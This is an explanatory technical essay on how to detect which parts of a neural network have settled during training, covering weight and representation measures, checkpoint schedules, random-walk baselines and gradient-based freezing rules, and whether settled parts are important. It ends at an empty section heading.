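# How to tell which parts of a neural network have settled during training, and whether they are the important parts

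## What it means for part of a network to settle

As a neural network trains, some of its parts change less and less until they more or less stop, while others keep changing until the last step. Researchers can detect which parts have settled from the training run itself, but it is risky to assume that those parts are the important ones.

A network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights are arranged in layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, which goes to the next layer. One common nonlinear function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

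Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function scores how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and the gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. An optimizer then moves the weights a short way against the gradient, over and over. Computing the gradient on all the training data at every step would cost too much, so each step uses a small random sample, a minibatch, whose gradient differs from the true one by a random error known as minibatch noise. The simplest version of the update is

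$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\big(g(\theta_k) + \xi_k\big)$$

where $\theta_k$ is the list of all weights after step $k$, $g$ is the true gradient, $\xi_k$ is the noise (smaller for larger minibatches) and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. Most large runs vary $\eta$ on a schedule: it climbs from near zero during a warmup, and later it usually falls again. A popular optimizer called Adam also keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the one by the root of the other, so that a weight with small but steady gradients moves about as far as a weight with large ones. Its variant AdamW shrinks every weight slightly at each step as well (weight decay).

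Pretraining is the long first training run on broad data. Fine-tuning is a shorter run that starts from the pretrained weights and uses narrower data. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during both, and most of the evidence about settling comes from comparing checkpoints.

Saying that part of a network has "settled" means little without a stated measure, stretch of training and tolerance. Four different things can stop changing: the weights, the representation, the shape of the loss around the weights, and the point where training will end up.

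### Weights and representations

In the most literal sense, part of a network has settled when its weights stop changing, but strictly speaking this may never happen. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) took five standard image classifiers that were already fully trained and ran ten more passes through the data. Performance had converged, but the weights kept moving. The length of each step stayed roughly constant, and the squared distance from the starting point grew as a power of the number of steps. This follows from the update rule, because its noise term keeps moving the weights as long as the learning rate is above zero, even where the true gradient is zero.

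A representation is the pattern of activations that a layer produces over a set of inputs. This definition goes back to *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), which treats each unit as the list of its responses to a fixed dataset, and a layer as the space those lists span. Any conclusion about a representation therefore depends on the inputs used to test it.

A tiny network shows how the weights and the representation can come apart. Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden ReLU units. Unit A has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 2. Unit B has incoming weights (0, 1) and outgoing weight 3. The output is

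$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

If A and B swap roles, A has (0, 1) and 3 while B has (1, 0) and 2. The output is the same sum in a different order, but all six weights have changed. The new weight vector is about 2.4 away from the old one, which is a large distance for a vector of length 3.9. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) use this kind of swap as their opening example of a weight change that leaves the function the same. A layer of ten units has about 3.6 million such reorderings.

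Whether the representation changed depends on how it is measured. The input (1, 0) used to switch on unit A and now switches on unit B, so anyone recording unit A alone would see a complete change. But the distance between the activations for any two inputs is the same as before. A score based only on how the layer arranges its inputs relative to each other, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), therefore shows no change, even though every weight changed.

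Training is unlikely to swap two units this cleanly. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) constructs a continuous path for the swap. The two units' incoming weights move together until they are equal, their outgoing weights even out, and the units then separate with their roles exchanged. In the middle of the path, the two units are equivalent to a single unit. If the task needs both, the loss is higher there, so a run near a minimum would have to increase its loss to complete the swap.

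Rescaling produces no such hump. If we gradually double A's incoming weights and divide its outgoing weight by the same factor at each step, the output never changes. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general formula for ReLU-like units. This time A's activations double, so the arrangement of the inputs changes too, and only the network's function stays the same. Deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step, have the same freedom. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes a random walk among weight settings that all compute the same function. A decoder fitted to the original hidden activations quickly stopped working during the walk.

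A layer's activations can also change while its own weights stay fixed, because the activations depend on the layer's input. For example, if an earlier layer starts to send unit A a signal twice as strong, A's activations double.

Changes of this kind are called representational drift. In its broad sense, the term covers any change in a representation over training, whether or not the outputs change. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) uses it only for changes that don't affect task performance, which is closer to how neuroscientists use it.

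*Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in weights and representations during ordinary training, using 18 pairings of a network with a dataset. After every minibatch, it measured the average size of the weight update and the fraction of ReLU units that flipped between on and off over a fixed set of inputs. It then put both curves on a common scale and compared their averages over the run. The weight curve averaged 3.85 times the flip curve, and the flip curve had the higher average for only one small network, trained on handwritten digits.

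That average leans heavily on four transformers (the architecture behind most language models) with ratios between 7 and 12. The other 14 pairings average about 2. The experiments also used no learning-rate schedule. In the GPT-2 run the weight updates stayed near their largest size almost from start to finish, and a decaying schedule would have shrunk them, so the size of the gap is partly a product of the set-up. On/off patterns are a coarse view of a representation in any case, since an activation can change a great deal without crossing zero. The direction of the result seems believable to me­—

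the size much less so.

Something like the unit swap also happens at a larger scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites work on language models in which an algorithm persisted during training while different components came to carry it out.

### The shape of the loss

The loss rises steeply in some directions around the current weights and barely at all in others. Curvature measures how fast it rises, and the Hessian matrix, the table of the loss's second derivatives, describes it fully to second order. A network can count as settled when this local shape stops changing, even if the weights are still moving in directions where the loss barely changes.

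The valley's shape depends on the optimizer's settings as well as on what the network has learned. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained language models with 93 million and 170 million parameters (weights and biases) and tracked the largest curvatures. These were very high just after the first update and then dropped sharply. This is one reason to raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training (warmup), because a step becomes unstable once the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, adjusted for the optimizer's rescaling. Later in training, the valley's width depended mostly on gradient noise, and small minibatches left the network in a wider valley than minibatches about sixteen times larger. So a steady curvature reading may reflect a constant batch size, and could shift if the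 batch size changed.

Curvature misses some kinds of flatness, so other researchers use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC through the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. The LLC plateaued several times, and between plateaus the model learned word-pair statistics, then longer common phrases, and then formed a circuit for continuing sequences that had already appeared in the text. Hoogland and colleagues treat the plateaus as brief pauses between stages of development, so a plateau can come right before a large change.

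### The outcome of training

A network can also be settled in the sense that the outcome of its training is fixed, even if its weights still have to change a lot. The test is to copy the network partway through training, disturb one copy, train both to the end and see whether they reach the same outcome.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained the two copies with different random data orders. They checked the networks on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If error along that line rose by less than 2 percentage points, they counted the copies as having reached the same region. Copies made at the start of training usually failed this test, with error along the line as high as that of random guessing. But ResNet-20, a small image classifier, passed when copied 3% of the way through training or later,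 and the larger ResNet-50 passed from about 20%. The region where ResNet-20 would end up was therefore fixed early in training, though the exact point within it was not.

How committed a network is to one region depends on the size of the disturbance. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all other randomness and changed the weights of one copy of a network once. Altering a single weight early in training sent the copies to different regions, but later it did not. Networks that could withstand ordinary training noise still diverged under larger disturbances. Pretrained networks were far more stable than fresh ones, although more pretraining made some language models less stable.

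As Kwok and colleagues point out, matching representations are not conclusive either. In the two-unit example, the original network and its swapped twin have identical representations by CKA, but averaging their weights gives both units incoming weights (0.5, 0.5) and outgoing weight 2.5. For the input (1, −1), the original and the twin both output 2, while the averaged network outputs 0.

All these experiments concern a whole network. They give no date at which one layer's fate was sealed.

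### Why people want to know

The oldest reason to look for settled layers is to save time and memory during training, since computing gradients for a layer that has finished changing wastes both. Raghu and colleagues found that layers near the input tend to reach their final representations first. They proposed freezing layers in that order, which means no longer updating them while the rest of the network continues to train.

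Other people want to protect what a network has already learned. Training on a new task tends to damage performance on old ones, and one remedy is to work out which parts the old tasks rely on and hold those in place. Holding too much in place can make new tasks harder to learn. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), image classifiers learned a sequence of tasks, and anchoring the representation of the first task suppressed drift but made the network worse at learning new ones.

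Researchers also want to know when particular behaviors and concepts form. If one formed during a known window, they can look at the data from that window, or intervene before it ends. Barez and colleagues give the example of induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence by looking back at its earlier occurrence. In one set of language models, these formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (word fragments) into training. Dates also limit which checkpoints an explanation covers, because an account of a mechanism that holds at one checkpoint may fail at another.

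The useful sense of "settled" depends on the purpose. To save computation, someone needs to know that further updates to a layer would not help. Someone trying to work out when a behavior formed cares more about when it became hard to change how that behavior would turn out, and weights that have stopped changing are only weak evidence of that.

### From settled to important

The importance of a part here means how much the network's performance drops when someone removes, resets or perturbs it. An intuitive argument that parts that have stopped changing are important is that the network learns its essential parts early in training, and after that any disturbance to them raises the loss, so the gradient pushes them back.

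A weight can also settle because the loss doesn't depend on it. A weight's gradient measures how much the loss responds to that weight, so in this case the gradient is zero and the weight stays where it is. For example, if unit B has a bias so negative that it never switches on for any training input, the gradients of its incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Without weight decay, those weights will never change again, and deleting B doesn't change the network's output on the training data. A needed unit at its optimum also has a true gradient of zero.

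Dead units are an extreme case, but milder cases are common. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the independent directions in which a single layer's weights could move without changing any output on 10,000 training images, provided no unit switched on or off. Once the networks fitted their data well, these made up between 16% and 64% of all directions in the second and third hidden layers. In the second layer, most of them exist because a ReLU unit's incoming weights matter only for the inputs that switch it on.

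Those images produce no gradient or minibatch noise along such directions, so plain gradient descent on them does not move the weights in those directions. But a layer can have thousands of these directions and still be indispensable. Minibatch noise affects a weight only through examples whose loss responds to that weight, so a weight that matters to many examples may keep fluctuating long after a useless one has stopped moving.

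## Recording a training run and choosing a reference point

Whether part of a network looks settled depends on when you save checkpoints, which inputs you run through them, and what you compare each checkpoint with. You make these choices before measuring anything, and some mistakes in them can't be fixed once the run is over.

### When to save checkpoints

Networks usually change fastest at the start of training, so evenly spaced checkpoints tend to be too sparse early on and denser than necessary later. Pythia, a family of language models built for research on training, avoids this with checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, then at every thousandth step up to 143,000 (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*). With ten checkpoints from step 1 to step 512, researchers can date an early event to within a factor of two.

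Evenly spaced samples can miss such an event. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled nine language models roughly every 20 billion tokens, which is reasonable for skills that appear one after another over hundreds of billions of tokens. But the induction heads that Barez and colleagues describe formed within the first 5 billion tokens, before the second sample at that spacing.

Researchers can also choose logarithmically spaced checkpoints from a long public run. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens, each at roughly two and a half times the token count of the one before. Many recent models train in several stages with different data, and each switch can cause new changes. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics,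 and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) restarted the doubling schedule at the beginning of each stage of Olmo 3 and added extra checkpoints near the end of each.

Storage limits how much of a training run can be recorded. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so Pythia's 154 checkpoints would need over 2 terabytes at that size. Restarting training from a checkpoint also requires the optimizer's running averages, the learning rate and the position in the data. A random projection of the weights takes far less space and roughly preserves lengths and angles, so it is a useful supplement to full checkpoints. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, compressed the 25 million weights of an image classifier to 30,000 numbers this way, which let them analyze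 every step over stretches of 1,500 steps. A projection can't reproduce the network's activations, so it only helps with questions about weights.

### Which inputs to use

Comparing representations, unlike comparing weights, requires running inputs through the network. These inputs have to be the same at every checkpoint, because otherwise a change of inputs looks like a change in the network.

Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, scored one set of text excerpts against a separate, fixed set of 15,000 reference excerpts. For each scored excerpt, they took its neighbors from the reference set and estimated in how many independent directions the representations around it vary. The reference set therefore didn't depend on which excerpts they chose to score. Both sets came from Pythia's training data, but the distribution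 of scores was similar for held-out text. That check is worth copying, since a representation could be stable on text the network has trained on and still be shifting on new text.

Using the final checkpoint to choose inputs is riskier. To follow a feature (a direction in a layer's activations), Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that activated it most strongly at the end of training and traced them back to the start. These inputs are bound to look alike at the end because they were picked for activating the same feature then. Xu and colleagues subtract the average similarity between random inputs, which corrects for a general rise in similarity but not for how the inputs were picked. Inputs picked in the same way at an early checkpoint would be a useful control.

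### What to compare each checkpoint with

The final checkpoint is the usual reference. Comparing earlier checkpoints with it shows when a part came close to its final state, but only after training is over, and the similarity score reaches 1 at the end regardless of what happened before. It also isn't always obvious which checkpoint is "final". *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) studied an OLMo model trained in two stages and compared checkpoints from the second stage with the last checkpoint of the first stage.

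The previous checkpoint is available during the run and shows how fast a part is currently changing, but comparing only with it can miss slow drift. Suppose a layer's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the previous checkpoint at each of 100 checkpoints. If the changes are in unrelated directions, the cosines multiply, and the last checkpoint has a cosine similarity of only 0.37 with the first.

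Comparing with the starting weights catches this drift and also works during the run. But comparing raw weights is misleading in wide networks, as Singh, He and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*. In a hidden layer with $n$ units, the initial weights have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the changes during training are of size $1/n$. As $n$ grows, the cosine between the initial and trained weights approaches 1, so the layer seems to have settled before it has learned anything. Comparing displacements from the initial weights avoids this problem.

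Another possible reference point is a separate, already trained model, perhaps a smaller one. Comparing a layer with this model during the run can show whether the layer is approaching a representation known to work. The comparison can't show that the layer has stopped changing. A low similarity score also doesn't prove that the layer is unfinished, because the layer may be heading for a different solution that works just as well.

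A second run with another random seed shows how much two equally good networks normally differ. If a layer has a similarity score of 0.8 with its own final checkpoint, but two finished runs score only 0.7 with each other, the remaining change may not matter much. This requires an extra training run, though both can run at the same time.

Units can swap places between runs, so scores that ignore their order, such as CKA, are better for comparing runs than weight similarity. Zero is also a misleading baseline for weight similarity. Singh and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.374 between two untrained copies of ResNet50 with different random weights. This similarity comes mainly from certain scaling weights that all start at 1.

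### What a random walk looks like

Suppose training only pushed the weights in random directions. Each step adds an independent random vector of typical length $\ell$, and there are very many weights. Let $D_t$ be the total displacement after $t$ steps and $R$ the sum of the remaining steps up to the last step, $T$. Then $D_T = D_t + R$.

Independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost exactly perpendicular. Squared lengths therefore add up, which gives $|D_t|^2 \approx t\ell^2$ and $|D_T|^2 \approx T\ell^2$. Because $D_t \cdot R \approx 0$, the product $D_t \cdot D_T$ is about $|D_t|^2$, and the cosine between the displacement at time $t$ and the final one is

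$$\cos(D_t, D_T) \approx \frac{|D_t|^2}{|D_t|\,|D_T|} = \frac{|D_t|}{|D_T|} \approx \sqrt{\frac{t}{T}}.$$

This value is 0.5 a quarter of the way through the run, 0.71 halfway and 0.9 at 81%. On a plot it looks like a network gradually approaching its solution, although nothing was learned and the weights move as fast at the end as at the beginning. Even at 81%, the remaining distance is $\sqrt{0.19}$, or 44%, of the whole displacement.

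A falling learning rate makes the illusion stronger. Singh and colleagues show that the cosine between a random walk at step $t$ and its endpoint at step $T$ is $\sqrt{H_t/H_T}$, where $H_t$ is the sum of the squared learning rates up to step $t$. They trained ResNet50 for 90 passes through the data and cut the learning rate tenfold after 30 passes and again after 60. On that schedule, a random walk has a cosine of 0.995 with its endpoint after only 30 passes. If the learning rate instead falls linearly to zero, the cosine is 0.70 after a fifth of the run and 0.94 at the halfway point.

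Using the previous checkpoint as the reference point causes a similar problem when checkpoints are evenly spaced. Under a constant learning rate, a random walk's displacements at steps 1,000 and 2,000 have a cosine of 0.71, but those at steps 142,000 and 143,000 have a cosine of 0.997. If the step number doubles from one checkpoint to the next, the cosine is always 0.71.

So a rising similarity to the final checkpoint needs a baseline before it counts as evidence. For a single layer, a rough baseline is the square root of a ratio computed from the checkpoints. The numerator is the sum of the squared lengths of the layer's changes between consecutive checkpoints up to $t$, and the denominator is the same sum up to $T$. Scores for activations have no formula this simple, but they have the same problem, because gradual movement of any kind usually brings a network closer to its final state.

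Real training differs from a random walk. Singh and colleagues plotted the cosines between all pairs of ResNet50 checkpoints and found much more consistent directions than in a random walk with the same kind of decay. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the training path of another version of ResNet50 with random walks using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The path looked like a random walk apart from an unusually dominant first direction, so they describe it as a random walk with a steady drift. They also proved that about 60% of the variance of a pure random walk lies along its first principal direction, and about 80% along the first two. A training path that seems to lie in a few dimensions is therefore weak evidence of structure.

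A part can beat the random-walk baseline without having settled. If it moves in a straight line at constant speed, its cosine with its final displacement is 1 at every step, even though it never stops moving. It helps to plot the remaining distance next to the cosine.

The opposite error is also possible, where a layer that has been at its minimum all along seems to settle only at the last moment. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyzed a walk in which every step pulls the weights a fraction $\alpha$ of the way back toward a minimum. In high dimensions, the walk ends up circling the minimum at a fixed distance. If it started at the minimum, the cosine between its position at step $t$ and its final position at step $T$ is $(1-\alpha)^{T-t}$ once it is circling. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the cosine is 0.37 a thousand steps before the end and reaches 0.9 only in about the last 105 steps.

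### A result that depended on the earliest checkpoints

The range of checkpoints can change a result as much as the choice of reference point. He, Shen and colleagues (*Learning to Read Out*, 2026) studied the unembedding matrix, the last set of weights in a language model. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that row with the final activations is the token's score as the next word.

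They fitted a single dictionary of 24,576 features, which are directions in the space of the rows, to all the rows of Pythia-1B at 32 checkpoints. Each feature keeps its identity throughout training, but its direction and strength can differ at every checkpoint. The strength of 24.1% of the features peaked early and then decayed. These features reached at least half their maximum strength within the first 62 steps and were clearly weaker after about step 2,200.

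OLMo-2-7B had few features like this. The two models might develop differently, or the difference might come from missing checkpoints, since the study's OLMo-2-7B checkpoints began at step 150. To find out, He and colleagues fitted a new dictionary to 32 checkpoints of the same Pythia-1B model, starting at step 256. The share of early-decaying features fell to 0.02%.

The difference arose in the fitting, not because the new curves start too late to show the peak. He and colleagues also cut the original curves to start at step 256, and 25.4% still fell in the early-decaying group. When the earliest checkpoints are included, the dictionary has to reconstruct rows that are still close to random, and it presumably uses features for them that it would otherwise use differently. A count of features that fade or settle therefore depends on both the model and the choice of checkpoints, so comparing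 two models requires using the same range of checkpoints for both.

The shares also varied with the dictionary's settings. In Pythia-160M, the early-decaying share fell from 46% to 7% as the penalty on using many features increased. The timing of the matrix's main reorganization varied much less, falling between steps 512 and about 1,600 in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries. Only two Pythia checkpoints are inside that window, so the timing is still approximate. To check whether six measures of change lined up by chance, He and colleagues shifted each one in time independently and counted how often the shifted measures lined up as well as the originals. This was rare in all three Pythia models ($p$ = 0.005 for two and 0.04 for the largest) but not in OLMo-2-7B ($p$ = 0.12).

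He and colleagues also found that the matrix can delay when learning shows up in the model's outputs. By step 512, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the final activations of Pythia-6.9B whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model itself still chose between verb forms no better than chance. Judging by outputs alone would therefore date this ability too late.

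In small models with 31 million parameters, raising the learning rate of the unembedding matrix alone from a quarter of normal to four times normal moved the median peak of its features from step 128 to step 32. The final losses stayed within 0.06 of each other. Each setting had only one run, but the results suggest that when a part develops can depend heavily on its learning rate, with little effect on how good the finished network is.

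### Public models with saved checkpoints

Most people who study settling use checkpoints that others have released. Xu and colleagues compiled a table of these in 2025, and the last four rows here add models released since then.

| Models | Public checkpoints | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 12B | 154 per model | Doubling steps to 512, then every 1,000 | Xu and colleagues |
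| Stanford CRFM GPT-2, 124M and 355M | 609 per run | Every 10 steps at first, every 1,000 from step 20,000; five runs per size | Xu and colleagues |
| Amber 7B | 360 | Numbered in sequence, not by training step | He and colleagues |
| Crystal 7B | 143 | Separate training phases; mix of code and text | He and colleagues |
| BLOOM 176B | 21 | Sparse | Xu and colleagues |
| OLMo, 1B and 7B | About 1,454 | 7B sparser than OLMo 2 before step 1,000 | He and colleagues |
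| OLMo 2, 7B and 13B | About 964 | 7B has checkpoints from step 150 or earlier | He and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B | Three stages | None between steps 0 and 1,000 | He and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 3B | Three stages | Every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens | He and colleagues |
| Apertus 8B | Up to 15 trillion tokens | First one after 210 billion tokens | Domenichelli and colleagues |
| Tri family | Released September 2025 | Widely spaced | He and colleagues |

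Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 came without intermediate checkpoints, according to Xu and colleagues. The newer releases in the table cover much longer training runs than Pythia, but they include few or no checkpoints from the first thousand steps. Pythia and the Stanford models are still better for studying early changes, and the Stanford models also allow comparisons between seeds.

Released checkpoint files can contain errors. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that 10 of 40 BLOOM checkpoints were exact duplicates, and dropped both members of each pair because there was no way to tell which step was correct. Any measure of change between the two would have been zero, making the network appear settled. In Pythia-1B, He and colleagues noticed that the unembedding matrix at step 116,000 is inconsistent with those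 at neighboring checkpoints, so a comparison with that checkpoint alone could suggest a sudden change. Comparing file checksums and plotting each checkpoint against its neighbors would catch both problems.

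## Rules based on gradients and weight updates

Training already computes gradients and weight updates, so using them to judge whether a part has settled takes little extra computation. The simplest rule is to count a part as settled once its updates are smaller than some threshold. Chee and Toulis (2017) point out in *Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant learning rate* that this rule suits procedures without randomness. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the minibatch training described earlier, noise keeps the weights moving even at a minimum, so a weight fluctuating around its best value can make larger updates than one still moving slowly toward it.

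Other rules use either how the size of the gradients changes over time or whether successive updates cancel out.

### Changes in size

AutoFreeze, a system for fine-tuning language models from Liu, Agarwal and Venkataraman (2021), in *AutoFreeze*, works on whole layers. It adds up each layer's gradients over a stretch of training and compares the length of that sum with the length of the previous one. The score of layer $l$ at check $K$ is

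$$s_{l,K} = \frac{\big|\,\|\Delta_{l,K-1}\| - \|\Delta_{l,K}\|\,\big|}{\|\Delta_{l,K-1}\|}$$

where $\Delta_{l,K}$ is the sum since the last check. Cho, Han and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyFreeze*, restate the rule with $\Delta$ as the layer's total weight update. Under plain SGD with a constant learning rate the two versions give the same score, but under Adam they can differ.

AutoFreeze runs this check five times per pass through the data. It starts at the input end and freezes each layer whose score is below the median for the layers still training, stopping at the first layer whose score is at or above the median.

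A low score means that the layer is changing at a constant speed, which may be fast. A layer whose accumulated update has length 10 in two successive intervals scores 0 and looks settled, even though it may be moving steadily in one direction. Another layer whose update length falls from 0.10 to 0.05 scores 0.5 and looks unsettled.

A second problem is that some layers are always below the median, whether or not any have settled. Suppose the scores for the 12 blocks of BERT, the language model Liu and colleagues fine-tuned, were noise, so that every check ranked the blocks in random order. The first block would be below the median half the time. On average, the rule would freeze 11 of the 12 blocks after about 17 checks, which is within a typical run of four passes.

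Liu and colleagues compared their rule with one that uses hindsight, freezing a layer once its similarity to its final state, measured with Raghu and colleagues' SVCCA score, exceeded 0.9. On two text datasets, the median rule matched the hindsight rule closely, while the 25th percentile froze too few layers. But the layers in these runs settled roughly in order from the input end, and AutoFreeze can only freeze them in that order, so the match might be due more to the order than to the gradients. Running the same rule with random scores could test this.

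GradES, from Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GradES*, works on individual weight matrices. Each layer of a transformer has attention matrices, which control how information moves between tokens, and the matrices of a small feed-forward network (MLP). GradES takes the gradient of each matrix $W$ at two successive steps and adds up the absolute differences over all entries:

$$G_W(t) = \sum_{i,j} \big|(\nabla W_t)_{ij} - (\nabla W_{t-1})_{ij}\big|.$$

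The method does not use $G_W$ during a grace period of about half the run, then permanently freezes a matrix the first time its $G_W$ falls below a threshold $\tau$. The grace period is necessary because gradients are also small during warmup. When Wen and colleagues removed it, training stopped immediately.

Confusingly, the paper also describes the statistic as the plain gradient norm, $\|\nabla W_t\|_1$, which adds up the absolute gradients themselves. It uses this version in the explanation of the method, the convergence proof and the variant for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains two small matrices alongside each large one. The two versions measure different things. The true gradient barely changes from one step to the next, so subtracting successive gradients removes most of it and leaves mainly minibatch noise.

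For example, two matrices might each have a million weights, with a threshold of 6.4, about what Wen and colleagues used for fully fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model. Matrix A is at its optimum, so its true gradient is zero, but the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 0.00001. Matrix B has a true gradient of 0.00001 in every entry and a tenth as much noise.

| | A: at its optimum, noisy | B: still drifting, quiet |
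|---|---|---|
| Summed difference of successive gradients | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| Plain gradient norm | 8.0 | 10.0 |

With the difference version, GradES freezes B, which has not settled, and never freezes A, which has. With the plain norm, it correctly leaves B unfrozen but still never freezes A. Larger minibatches would reduce the noise enough that A would eventually be frozen, although A itself would not have changed.

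Because $G_W$ is a sum over entries, it also depends on the size of the matrix. Wen and colleagues tuned the threshold by hand, and their values for language models range from 0.0012 to 6.4. They found that attention matrices settled two to three times sooner than MLP matrices, and that the key and value projections, which are two of the attention matrices, settled first. Some of this difference in timing could come from matrix size, since MLP matrices typically have more entries than attention matrices, and in many current language models the key and value projections have the fewest. Dividing $G_W$ by the number of entries would remove the effect of size, but not the effect of the noise.

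### Whether updates cancel out

A part that is getting somewhere makes updates that add up, while one that hovers around a point makes updates that cancel. The natural measure is net displacement divided by total path length. For a single weight with updates $u_1, \dots, u_r$ over a window of $r$ steps, it is

$$P = \frac{|u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_r|}{|u_1| + |u_2| + \dots + |u_r|}.$$

For a layer, the updates are vectors and the bars mean length. The ratio is 1 if every update points the same way and 0 if the part ends up where it started. For a random walk of $r$ steps, it is typically about $1/\sqrt{r}$.

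In *Communication-Efficient Federated Learning with Adaptive Parameter Freezing*, Chen, Xu and colleagues applied this measure to LeNet-5, a small image classifier. They wanted to avoid sending weights that had stopped changing during federated learning, where many devices train one model together. They used windows of 500 updates and called a weight stable once its ratio fell below 0.01. Pure noise gives an average ratio of 0.045 over such a window, but single weights vary widely around that average, and about 14% of them would fall below 0.01 by chance. A large layer moving at random would stay very close to 0.045 and practically never fall below 0.01, so the same threshold means different things for a weight and for a layer.

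Chen and colleagues found that weights within one layer stabilized at very different times, and concluded that the layer is too coarse a unit. I expect some of that spread to be real, but chance alone would also produce some.

A longer window lets the ratio detect slower drift. If a weight drifts at each step by 2% of the typical noise per step, the drift takes 2,500 steps to match the random wandering. In a window of 500 steps, the weight looks much like one with no drift.

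Momentum distorts the ratio in the other direction. Many optimizers use momentum, which makes each update a mixture of recent gradients, so neighboring updates resemble each other even if the gradients are pure noise. A common momentum setting of 0.9 raises the noise level over a long window by a factor of about 4.4, to roughly 0.19 for 500 steps. A weight that is only fluctuating can therefore seem to be making some progress.

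Storing a whole window of updates for every weight takes a lot of memory, so Adaptive Parameter Freezing (APF), the method Chen and colleagues built on this measure, replaces the sums with moving averages. At check $K$, let $\Delta_K$ be the change in a weight since the last check. APF updates two numbers:

$$E_K = \alpha E_{K-1} + (1-\alpha)\Delta_K, \qquad A_K = \alpha A_{K-1} + (1-\alpha)|\Delta_K|,$$

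and the score is $|E_K|/A_K$. The averaging factor $\alpha$ controls how quickly old updates fade.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.9$. If the updates are all +1, both averages approach 1 and so does the score. If they alternate between +1 and −1, $A$ still approaches 1, but $E$ ends up alternating between $+c$ and $-c$, where $c = -0.9c + 0.1$. Solving this gives $c = 0.1/1.9$, so the score is about 0.05. If the updates are normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance $v$ of $E$ satisfies $v = 0.81v + 0.01\sigma^2$. The standard deviation of $E$ is therefore about $0.23\sigma$, and the average score is also about 0.23.

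Alternating updates score $(1-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)$, and noise scores the square root of that on average. Chen and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.99$ and started with a threshold of 0.05, which they halved whenever 80% of the weights were frozen.

| Updates | Score with $\alpha = 0.9$ | Score with $\alpha = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| All in one direction | 1 | 1 |
| Alternating | 0.053 | 0.005 |
| Pure noise, on average | 0.23 | 0.07 |
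| Share of pure-noise weights below 0.05 at a given check | about 14% | about 43% |

Anyone who changes the averaging factor also has to change the threshold. With an averaging factor of 0.9, a threshold of 0.05 narrowly rejects even weights that alternate perfectly. The weights it accepts are mostly noisy ones whose average happens to be near zero, so many of them would fail a few checks later. With a factor of 0.99, the same threshold easily accepts alternating weights, and it accepts noisy ones a little less than half the time. It would accept a weight that drifts by 2% of the noise per check almost as often, about 41% of the time.

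A weight that never moves has a score of zero divided by zero. The weights of the dead unit described earlier are an example, provided there is no weight decay. Programmers usually avoid the error by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the score 0, so the weight counts as settled.

APF briefly freezes a weight that passes the check, then lets it train again and repeats the check. If the weight passes again, the next freeze is longer by a fixed amount, and if it fails, the next freeze is half as long. APF repeats the check because some LeNet-5 weights held still between passes 100 and 200 through the data and then started moving again. Chen and colleagues argue that a better statistic of a weight's own recent updates would not have helped, because these weights had behaved just like the ones that stayed still.

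The opposite problem occurs in larger networks. *Synchronize Only the Immature Parameters*, a later paper by Chen, Xu and colleagues, plots sampled weights from the image classifiers ResNet-18 and VGG-16 that kept drifting or wandering after accuracy had peaked. The ratio correctly shows that these weights hadn't settled, but their movement no longer affected accuracy.

### The sign of successive gradients

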